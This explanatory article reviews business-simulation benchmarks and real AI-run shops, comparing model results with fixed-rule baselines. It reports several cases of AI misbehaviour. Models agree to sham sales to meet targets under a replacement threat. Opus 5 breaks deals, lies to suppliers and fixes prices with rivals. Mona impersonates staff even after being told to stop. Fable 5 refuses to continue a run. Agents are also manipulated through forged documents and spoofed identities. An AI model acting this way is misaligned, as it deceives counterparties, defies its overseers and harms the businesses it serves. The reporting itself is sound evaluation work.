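The model works by writing Python programs that call 34 tools. It sets prices and usage limits, buys advertising, pays for product development and customer support, rents computing capacity, bargains with large business customers and posts on social media. It can also search 19 database tables of orders, cancellations, support tickets and other records. It can take any number of actions in a simulated week. At the start of each week, it loses the record of its own actions, except for a memory file that it writes for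 itself, so the reason for a price rise, for example, is lost unless the model noted it there.

The simulator hides what customers want. Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the company can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum budget and a curve that gives the lowest quality they will accept at each price. The product's quality is a single number.

Suppose a customer requires a quality of at least 50 to pay $12 a month and at least 70 to pay $25. NovaMind's quality is 60, so she takes the $12 plan. Then a rival launches something better, her requirements rise by 15 points, and she cancels on her next billing day. The model receives only a record of the cancellation, and has to infer from thousands of such records whether the cause was the price, the product, an outage or a rival.

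Spending also comes long before income. Advertising and development cost money every day, customers pay once a month, and research projects finish at unpredictable times.

### From a million dollars to profit or bankruptcy

In the best run, Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 while paying for advertising, development and capacity. Its cash later rose to $12.6 million, with several large falls on the way. The model kept a fairly small group of customers to the end. It spent 88 per cent of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which simulated rivals copy more slowly than general ones. On day 469 it was still writing programs to forecast its cash under different cancellation rates.

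In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers fastest, let their number shrink to zero by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. In its other two runs, it went bankrupt around day 190. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, so the difference probably came from the model's decisions rather than an unlucky market.

| | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs (of 3) |
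|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | Nothing | 3 |

Only three of the 16 models ever finished a run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average. Opus 4.7 failed in a more common way. It soon began to spend less, wait and protect its cash, which then slowly ran down.

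Scoring models by the best of three runs overstates how well erratic ones usually do. In a typical run GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt, whereas Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 always survived but never made money. The scores have also changed since the project's first web page, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which listed GPT-5.5's best run at above $1 million. According to that page, one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place in the other two, so at least in that version, the results credited to Fable 5 came partly from Opus 4.8.

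### What the failures had in common

Chen and colleagues conclude that models can take sensible single actions but fail when those actions have to build on each other over time, feedback is slow, and much of the market is hidden. They compared two strong models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with three of the weakest. The strong models put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each group, forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately, and used the word "if" more often in their notes, usually when planning for problems.

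These comparisons are weak evidence about causes. A model that goes bankrupt within weeks will differ from a successful one in almost everything it does, and counting the word "if" is a crude measure of planning. Experiments that change the simulator are more informative. When the researchers removed the competitors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the task much easier, so a large part of the difficulty lies in adapting to a changing market. They also cut the period to 50 days, and every model they tried still lost money. They take this as a sign that models are weak at short-term goals too, but a company that has to spend money to attract its first customers may need more than 50 days to earn it back, even if it is run well.

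Some of the shortfall comes from how people set the models up. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in the researchers' own minimal program, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. With these tools, both models took far fewer actions per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which are meant for software engineering, were the reason. The models had the same business knowledge in either setup, so this part of the shortfall is a failure to elicit what they can do.

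### Why fixed rules did better

The program that beat every model uses very simple rules. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and never changes these prices. It sells to only one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000, and it adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It does no market research and never negotiates.

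The rule-based program that outperformed the models had advantages they lacked. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of its rules on the same random seed they used for the models, and reported the best result. The program also looked up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's own table, which the models had no access to. Each model started every run without information from the previous one.

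The result does show that a steady, simple plan could make a lot of money in this market. The models didn't have the 24 complete runs it took to find that plan, so too little feedback, one of the four explanations of a poor result, fits well here. To check this, researchers could let a model keep its notes through 24 practice runs and then test both the model and the rules on a new seed.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a perfect manager could finish with about $2.2 billion. They assume that the company wins and keeps every customer group at the highest possible price, then cut the total by about half to allow for friction. Nobody has found a strategy that comes close to that figure, so it is a poor guide to what a skilled person would earn.

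### The other CEO-Bench

A second paper from June 2026 uses the same name for an unrelated test. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, wrote 13 scenarios in which a chief executive has to move money between parts of a company while four senior colleagues disagree about where it should go. (Turing's *CEO Bench* is a third test, made up of office tasks inside an invented company.)

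In one scenario, a growing unit needs investment, but the company has cash for only 8.2 months. The finance chief warns that a large shift could make lenders review their loans. The technology chief says the unit can't absorb more than six percentage points of extra funding until it has better infrastructure, and the marketing chief wants to move 20 to 25 per cent at once. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12 per cent and scored 85 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku largely followed the marketing chief's plan, moved 21 per cent and scored 54.

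Excessive caution was the most common fault. The models' plans nearly always obeyed the budget rules, but the researchers judged that they moved too little money in 21 of 65 attempts. Even Haiku, which was so bold in that scenario, could be too cautious. When the market for a unit it had been funding shrank by 35 per cent, Haiku moved only 3 per cent of the money away.

Weighing the advice of people who disagree is closer to the social side of management than anything in NovaMind. But in this test a single model invents all four advisers' opinions and then makes the decision, so no adviser takes offence, hides a failure or defends a budget. The researchers used a fixed formula to set how bold a plan should be. The five models are also small or old, and each tried each scenario only once. Dai and colleagues leave a comparison with business students or executives to future work, so we don't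 know whether people would be bolder.

### Eight companies in one market

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight models ran rival companies in one market for 500 days, whereas NovaMind's competitors are part of the simulator. Each company had $500,000 in cash and some stock. The models set prices, ordered goods, advertised, developed products and bid for large orders, and could change their plans every seven days.

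Customers again follow an equation, which turns each offer's attractiveness into the probability that a customer chooses it. If a customer has three equally attractive options, two companies' products and buying nothing, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. When one company cuts its price, its product's chance rises and the chances of the other two options fall.

Yan and colleagues also wrote a set of fixed rules, the Rule CEO, and ran it in each model's place in turn. A company's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it had at the start. Each line of the table averages 24 results.

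| | Average profit or loss | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,900 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,400 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0% |
| Rule CEO | −$47,300 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,800 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,300 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,400 | 13% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,900 | 38% |

The Rule CEO came fourth, ahead of five models. Yan and colleagues had chosen its settings after trials in 75 simulated markets, so it too had more practice than any model. Qwen's small profit became a loss in some repeated runs, so only Astra and Sol clearly beat the Rule CEO and made a profit.

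Astra and Sol made money in different ways. Astra kept trimming its stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on advertising and capacity, sold more, and cut back when demand weakened. The seven rivals together did $350,000 better when Astra replaced the Rule CEO, and $221,000 worse when Sol replaced it and took more of their customers. These totals varied a lot between runs, and only four of the 56 effects of one model on another were reasonably stable.

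A good manager in this market has to anticipate what rivals will do from their prices alone, because the companies can't talk to each other.

### Haggling over coffee

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates 90 days of coffee trading among two farms, two roasters and two shops, each run by a model. The firms send each other messages, make offers and agree on when to pay. The tested model runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Equations determine how shoppers respond to price, weather, the day of the week and a festival.

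The revised study covers several models released in September 2026 or later, as well as a program that prices its coffee by fixed rules.

| Model running the roaster | Average profit or loss | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +$15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +$5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | +$3,559 | 28% |
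| Fixed rules | +$3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | +$2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +$2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

Five of eight models beat the rules, but the rules' results varied too much across the three runs for Kimi's lead over them to be meaningful. Sonnet 5.5 and Astra were far ahead of the other models, but Sonnet earned only about half of Sugiura and colleagues' optimistic estimate of what is possible.

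Sonnet made much of its profit by bargaining. It typically offered farmers 15 per cent less than they asked, while other models offered 2 to 9 per cent less. Farmers turned down more of Sonnet's offers, but then lowered their asking prices. So Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram, while the others paid $5 to $7.

Bargaining with suppliers is the closest any of these simulations comes to handling people, but Sonnet 5.5 was bargaining with copies of itself. The main runs therefore can't show whether it judges suppliers well or just knows how much its copies will concede. The same offers might offend a farmer who has sold to the roaster's family for years.

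CoffeeBench also includes a little of what Collins calls relational knowledge. One farm delivers reliably, while the other is cheaper to run but often ships late or short. Someone who knew this could explain it in a sentence, but nobody tells the roasters, so they have to find out by trading, as a new buyer would.

### Sham sales

No tested model cheated in the ordinary runs. Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. The target was higher than any model had reached in that time.

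Astra, running one of two rival coffee roasters, proposed on the first day that each sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, with no payment due for 90 days. Each would record $30,000 of revenue, though neither would be better off. When Sonnet 5.5 ran the other roaster, it refused because the sale would have no economic substance. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a second copy of Astra each agreed in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in two.

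The researchers next set a profit target. Two copies of Astra sold each other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each recorded the sale as profit and kept its purchase on the books at the full price. One later turned down real orders from both shops, because roasting would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first. Such trades became rare when the simulator ended by revaluing the stock at market prices.

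Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. Astra evidently already understood why swapping overpriced coffee would be fraud, but it did not act on that knowledge until prompted, which is a milder form of the disconnect that Broersen describes. A company can't count on its instructions to include the right sentence every time, especially for a scheme nobody has thought of.

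### Vending machines

Andon Labs, which also lets models run real shops, created Vending-Bench, the simplest and oldest of these simulated businesses. A model operates a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as suppliers who try to cheat. A model's score is the average of five runs.

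Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 in this test. They say its balance grew fairly steadily once it had found good suppliers and products, whereas at NovaMind it had to spend heavily for weeks before earning anything. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year.

In the newest results, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed by running neighbouring vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street, and could email each other under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

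Opus 5 evidently understood what its rivals wanted to hear. It broke eleven agreements, which suggests that the other models were slow to lose trust in it, though the count may cover several runs. Neighbouring shopkeepers would soon stop making deals with someone who did this, and agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in many countries anyway.

The results above don't include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Surge AI lists in its rankings for professional tasks.

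### Are simulated people too simple?

A common objection to all these tests is that the people in them are too simple to call for tacit social knowledge. In NovaMind's negotiations with business customers, for example, each buyer has a highest acceptable price, and its counter-offers approach that price by a fixed formula. If the limit is $100 and the buyer starts at $60, it might offer $80 next and then $90. The seller only needs to hold out for a few rounds and settle before the buyer gives up. Noticing that a buyer is worried about a boss or dislikes being rushed would not help the seller.

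Polanyi's paradox limits what a simulator can include. To simulate a customer with equations, a programmer has to state how the customer behaves. Chen and colleagues used published findings, for example that bad experiences weigh more heavily than good ones. The simulator leaves out anything managers know about customers but can't put into words, so that knowledge can't help anyone who plays. An experienced manager and a clever newcomer would differ mainly in how well they plan, keep notes and draw conclusions from noisy records.

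NovaMind also has no employees, so the model never has to hire anyone, encourage them or persuade them to stay. Formulas turn the money spent on development and support into quality and solved problems. Chen and colleagues list several omissions, including fundraising and any change to the product that a single quality number can't express.

Using language models to play people solves part of this, because nobody has to write down the rules. A model playing a farmer can act offended or reverse a decision. But it can only draw on what it has learned about how people behave, and the simulated customers described earlier put up too little resistance. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench on similar grounds, because its language-model suppliers may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. If the tested model and the model playing the people learned the same mistakes from the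 same text, the test won't reveal them.

| Test | Who plays the other people? | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench (Chen and colleagues) | Equations, almost entirely | None |
| CEO-Bench (Dai and colleagues) | The tested model | None |
| CEO Arena | Equations for customers, models for rivals | None |
| CoffeeBench | Equations for shoppers, models for other firms | None |
| Vending-Bench | A model for suppliers | Yes |
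| Vending-Bench 2 | A model for suppliers | Only Andon Labs' estimate of a good strategy |

Only the original Vending-Bench has a measured human result. Aigazine reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model since overtaken, beat that result when run through its maker's own service. The other tests have no human scores, so it is unclear whether a model that bankrupts NovaMind manages it worse than most people would.

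These simulations are therefore weak evidence of whether models lack tacit social knowledge. Models' low scores are better evidence that they have trouble planning and learning from delayed results, since the tests involve little else. A high score wouldn't show that a model has tacit social knowledge either, because it could master every equation in the simulation and still be unable to calm an angry customer.

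CoffeeBench would be the easiest to improve, because a person could take over one of its firms. Experienced coffee buyers could run the roaster for comparison, or real farmers could run the farms and decide whether to accept Sonnet's offers. A firm can issue up to 20 commands a day, or 1,800 in a full run, so each participant would need to be paid for several days.

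## What happens when models run real shops and teams?

Running a shop takes information that nobody enters in its accounts. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), called it "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. Each piece may fit in a sentence, but different people hold different pieces, and many go out of date before anyone collects them. For example, a barista might know that the builders who buy breakfast at her café finish their job on Friday. Unless she tells the manager, the café will order too many rolls for Monday.

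Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm stores much of its knowledge in routines. Each employee knows their own part, and repeating the routine preserves the whole, even if nobody could write it down. Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce between people who want different things. For example, a manager and her staff may have settled, without discussing it, that arriving ten minutes late is fine but an hour late is not.

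Unlike real companies, simulated ones mostly lack customers and employees who have interests of their own, remember how a manager treated them, and sometimes test her for fun.

### A fridge in the lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was more text than it could process at once.

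Claudius found suppliers quickly, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer wanted, and refused requests for dangerous items. But it lost money. The largest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Other employees wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, and charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take it for free.

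Customers talked Claudius into giving discounts and some free items. One customer pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if they made up 99 per cent of customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could evidently follow the argument, so the reversal seems to have come from poor memory, a habit of pleasing people, or both. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

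One episode fits none of these explanations. Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

### A car for a dollar

Other offices had similar trouble. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines, which used six models and served more than 500 customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that sales totalled over $14,000 but that no agent (a model that acts by itself over long periods) made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

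At one machine, Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, and confirmed that this included a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer bought $50,000 of credit at this rate, the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit itself. It later calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and cancelled orders.

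Andon Labs calls this a lack of general reason as well as a desire to please. But a customer had also asked the agent to begin every message with a score for trust and a score for business, and it seemed to prioritise raising those scores over making a profit. Reminding agents that they were supposed to make money, and asking whether a plan was feasible, often corrected their behaviour. These reminders didn't tell the agent what a car costs, so it probably already had that information.

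Another customer got further by exploiting a technical flaw. Slack showed the agent only people's names, so the customer made a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The order failed because a person had to approve every purchase. Even a perfect judge of character might have made the same mistake, since the message appeared to come from the boss.

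### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of December 2025 describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a constant view of what it had paid for its stock. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

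Several changes came at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which is close to what Nelson and Winter meant by a routine, except that people wrote this one down and imposed it.

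Adding a second agent as a boss helped much less. The boss, called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, much as the models that estimated everyday norms made the same errors. A third agent, which made T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate role.

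One customer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. But when someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for the name "Big Dawg", then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius responded by announcing that Mihir had been elected chief executive.

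Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also fooled the agents when they took over the testing. They forged a board document suspending Cash's powers, and the agents accepted it and gave everything away. By mid-2026, an Andon Labs agent called Vendo was harder to fool. In a test with about 25 journalists from *Fortune*, it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff, according to PureSource News. It still lost track of several orders, marked items as bought when they weren't, and placed a panicked order the night before the event. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said it does well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. The two tests involved different people and tricks, so they can't establish a trend, but in the *Fortune* test the remaining problem was keeping records rather than detecting deception.

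### A boutique and a café

FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* reports that Andon Labs concluded vending machines had become too easy for the best models. In 2026 the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna picked the stock of books, candles, games and prints, commissioned a mural, and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off. SFist (2026) reports that Luna then failed to schedule staff for opening day.

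Luna predicted a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. LobsterBlog gives a remaining balance of $61,186 after five months, which would mean a loss of about $39,000, so one of the two may have confused the loss with the balance. If rent comes out of the budget, it accounts for $30,000 of the first four months' spending. The host of a podcast about the shop thought its selection of goods felt "off", according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. This is one visitor's taste, but customers make this kind of judgement without explaining it.

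In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café. Under its management, the café's funds fell from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 kronor in under three months, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The café had to pay a $13,000 deposit, which would account for nearly half the loss if it came out of the same money. Many new cafés and boutiques also lose money in their first months under human managers, and nobody opened a comparable café and boutique with a person in charge.

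The errors are more informative than the balance. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times. One emergency delivery came at five in the morning, so a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes going off, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

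Anyone who had spent a morning in that kitchen would have known about the stove. Mona works in cycles of about half an hour and is usually inactive when a customer walks in, according to Business Today (2026). It therefore misses most of the local knowledge Hayek described, unless a barista thinks to report it. The tinned tomatoes are harder to explain by distance, because even someone who has never been to Stockholm can know what people expect in a fresh sandwich.

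Mona did well at some tasks that involve people. It charged a customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up $317 to have a pastry named after the company for three months. It also emailed the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name, on the theory, possibly correct, that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name.

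Across these businesses, similar-looking mistakes had different causes and needed different repairs.

| Mistake | Most likely failure | What stopped or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Lack of tools | Claudius could look up what it had paid |
| Discounts for anyone who asked | Misjudging people, or giving in to them | Better prompts, and customers grew tired of asking |
| MacBooks for $5 | Lack of information about who was writing | A person had to approve purchases |
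| Eggs for a kitchen with no stove | Lack of local information | The baristas explained |

Nearly all of these accounts come from Anthropic or Andon Labs. Andon Labs earns most of its money by testing models for AI companies before release, as Sources notes, so memorable failures are good publicity for it. Journalists have visited the shops and spoken to staff, but nobody independent has published the full logs.

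### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna's first dismissal of an employee could count as any of the three kinds of failure. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts at the San Francisco shop, once opening it 68 minutes late. Six days before hiring anyone, Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the others pass. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that for months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training without taking any step that affected the employee's contract.

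Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the employee go, and the lab's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Luna could have made this mistake even with a perfect memory, by misjudging people. It answered each of the 17 late arrivals kindly, and perhaps did not predict that this would teach the employee that the rule did not matter. Its other behaviour fits this explanation. *Entrepreneur* reports that it approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and posted one employee's pay in a public channel. *The New York Times* quoted another employee, Kaia Rivera, who called it probably the most lenient boss she had ever had. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in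 Luna's name, had stated that if an employee performed badly, Luna would "work with them first". If this explanation is right, Luna needs a better understanding of how staff respond to leniency.

The delay could also have come from missing local information. Luna was not there in person to face a disappointed customer outside a locked shop, and may not have heard how colleagues felt about covering for someone. If so, a time clock or a weekly talk with the other employees would fix this. This reading explains less, because Luna had security cameras and had formally recorded six late arrivals, already more than its own rule required. It may still explain why the lateness did not seem urgent to Luna.

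The third possibility is that Luna no longer had the handbook in its context. Each late arrival would then have looked like the first, and a friendly answer to a first late arrival is reasonable. Rivera also told the *Times* that she has to boss the boss and that Luna "forgets things".

Prompting the AI to search its memory was what fixed the problem, which favours the third reading. Andon Labs also replayed the situation with seven models and says most would have done the same, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Models can apparently make this decision when given the facts.

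But the prompt that restored the handbook also asked whether the employee was still a good fit, which hints at the answer. LobsterBlog, relaying a report in *TIME*, says that Luna first recommended a formal warning and chose dismissal only after a leading question. If the employee had never had a formal warning, that first recommendation was what the handbook prescribed. To tell the readings apart, Andon Labs could have shown Luna the handbook without asking a question and waited for the next late arrival.

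The fix did not last. In July, after the dismissal, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and recorded no issue, News Anyway reports. Luna had run on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal (Stan says Sonnet 4.6) and was running on Claude Fable 5 by the July incident, according to an Andon Labs post reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* The newer model was still lenient. A program that showed Luna the rule and the running count at every late arrival might help, as compulsory price research helped Claudius, but Andon Labs has not reported trying one.

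Even with a perfect memory, Luna would have had to judge how strictly to enforce the handbook. Staff in most workplaces follow looser, unwritten rules, and a manager who suddenly enforced every line of the handbook could lose good people. Luna had no such rules to go by, because the shop was new and the only precedents were its own replies.

### Interviewing 70,000 applicants

A single dismissal can't show whether models assess workers well. The best field evidence is on hiring, from *Voice AI in Firms* by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025). A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants, mainly for customer service jobs, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and made the hiring decisions.

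Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12 per cent more job offers, and 18 per cent more of them started work. They were also 17 per cent more likely to start and stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted the opposite. This is strong evidence that a model can get useful information out of strangers, at least in a structured interview for a job that the firm fills thousands of times. People still made the hiring decisions, so the result doesn't show that a model can judge who will be good at the job. It also doesn't show whether a model can manage the same few people for months, which Luna had difficulty doing.

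### Office work without colleagues

Tests of office work could show whether the trouble is specific to shops, but the best-known ones involve few people. TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024 and now mainly of historical interest, tested models on 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Some tasks required asking a colleague for information, and language models played the colleagues. The best agent in the first round finished 24 per cent of the tasks.

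Some of the agents' failures were social. In one task, a colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent declared the task finished without speaking to that person. In another, an agent couldn't find the right person in the company's chat program, so it renamed someone else to match. The simulated colleagues had no deadlines and no reason to withhold anything, so the simulated office was easier to work in than a real one.

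OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, uses real work products from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience compare a model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 48 per cent of comparisons, and by December OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2, though both models are old by late 2026. Each task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, so GDPval doesn't test whether a model can find out what a client wants, which often takes tacit social knowledge, or respond to the client's objections.

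The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, gave models 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and video games. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, a figure that is also a year old. The result is weak evidence about how models deal with clients, because the researchers left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Many submissions failed because files were corrupt or incomplete, or because the work looked amateurish. Corrupt or incomplete files can be explained without any lack of social knowledge, while professional-looking work takes taste as well as technical skill.

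## What training data and feedback would these tasks need?

A model can learn from examples of good work or from feedback on its own attempts. For judgement tasks such as writing a novel or running a shop, the examples are incomplete, and the feedback usually has to come from people.

### Four sources of data

Finished works are the most plentiful source. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite a count of about 66,000 works of fiction dated before 2000 and 680,000 dated later in LibGen, a pirate library whose books AI companies have used for training. In a copyright case, a judge noted that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books of all kinds from LibGen and two million from another pirate site. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that the company also scanned millions of printed books. A model can learn from such books what a published page looks like, but they rarely include abandoned chapters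 or manuscripts that every publisher rejected. The model is therefore trained mostly on chapters that editors have already fixed, with few of the weak drafts from which editors partly learn their trade.

Records of audience behaviour include failures as well as successes. The Upworthy archive has 128,217 rows of headlines with the number of people who saw and clicked each one, so losing headlines appear beside the ones that beat them. WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from suggested ideas and vote on them, has more than a million stories. Platforms hold most records of this kind and decide who may use them. Jung and An dropped one set of short videos because its terms allowed use only in a prediction contest. Amazon presumably knows where readers give up on a novel, because it pays Kindle Unlimited authors by the number of pages read, but it doesn't know why readers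 stop.

Experts can supply some of the reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges wrote two to five sentences about each choice and pointed to passages in the text. But expert judgements are slow to collect. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses only 263 pairs of stories, poems and other texts, which 11 professional evaluators scored from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The evaluators first spent eight hours learning to apply the scale consistently, which suggests that a phrase like "emotional resonance" didn't convey the standard by itself. A model could learn more from an editor's marked-up manuscripts than from scores, because the manuscripts show both the weak version and the correction, but they usually stay with the author and the publisher.

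The most important training data for running an organisation would be records of decisions and their outcomes. A publisher's files might show which manuscripts it bought, what it paid and how each one sold. Companies keep such files private, so outsiders can't tell how much usable material exists. The files also can't show how a rejected manuscript would have sold if the publisher had bought it, and they may omit the real reason for a decision. Minutes might record that the board promoted the stronger candidate, when in fact two department heads had privately agreed that they couldn't work with the other one. Businesses run by models have fuller records, since an agent such as Luna leaves a written trace of almost everything it does, but Luna's logs would mainly provide examples of lenient management.

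| Source | What it teaches | How much exists | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished works | What published writing looks like | Millions of books | Publishers, libraries, AI companies | Abandoned drafts, unpublished books |
| Audience records | What people click, finish or vote for | A vast amount, but little from randomised tests | Mostly platforms | People's reasons |
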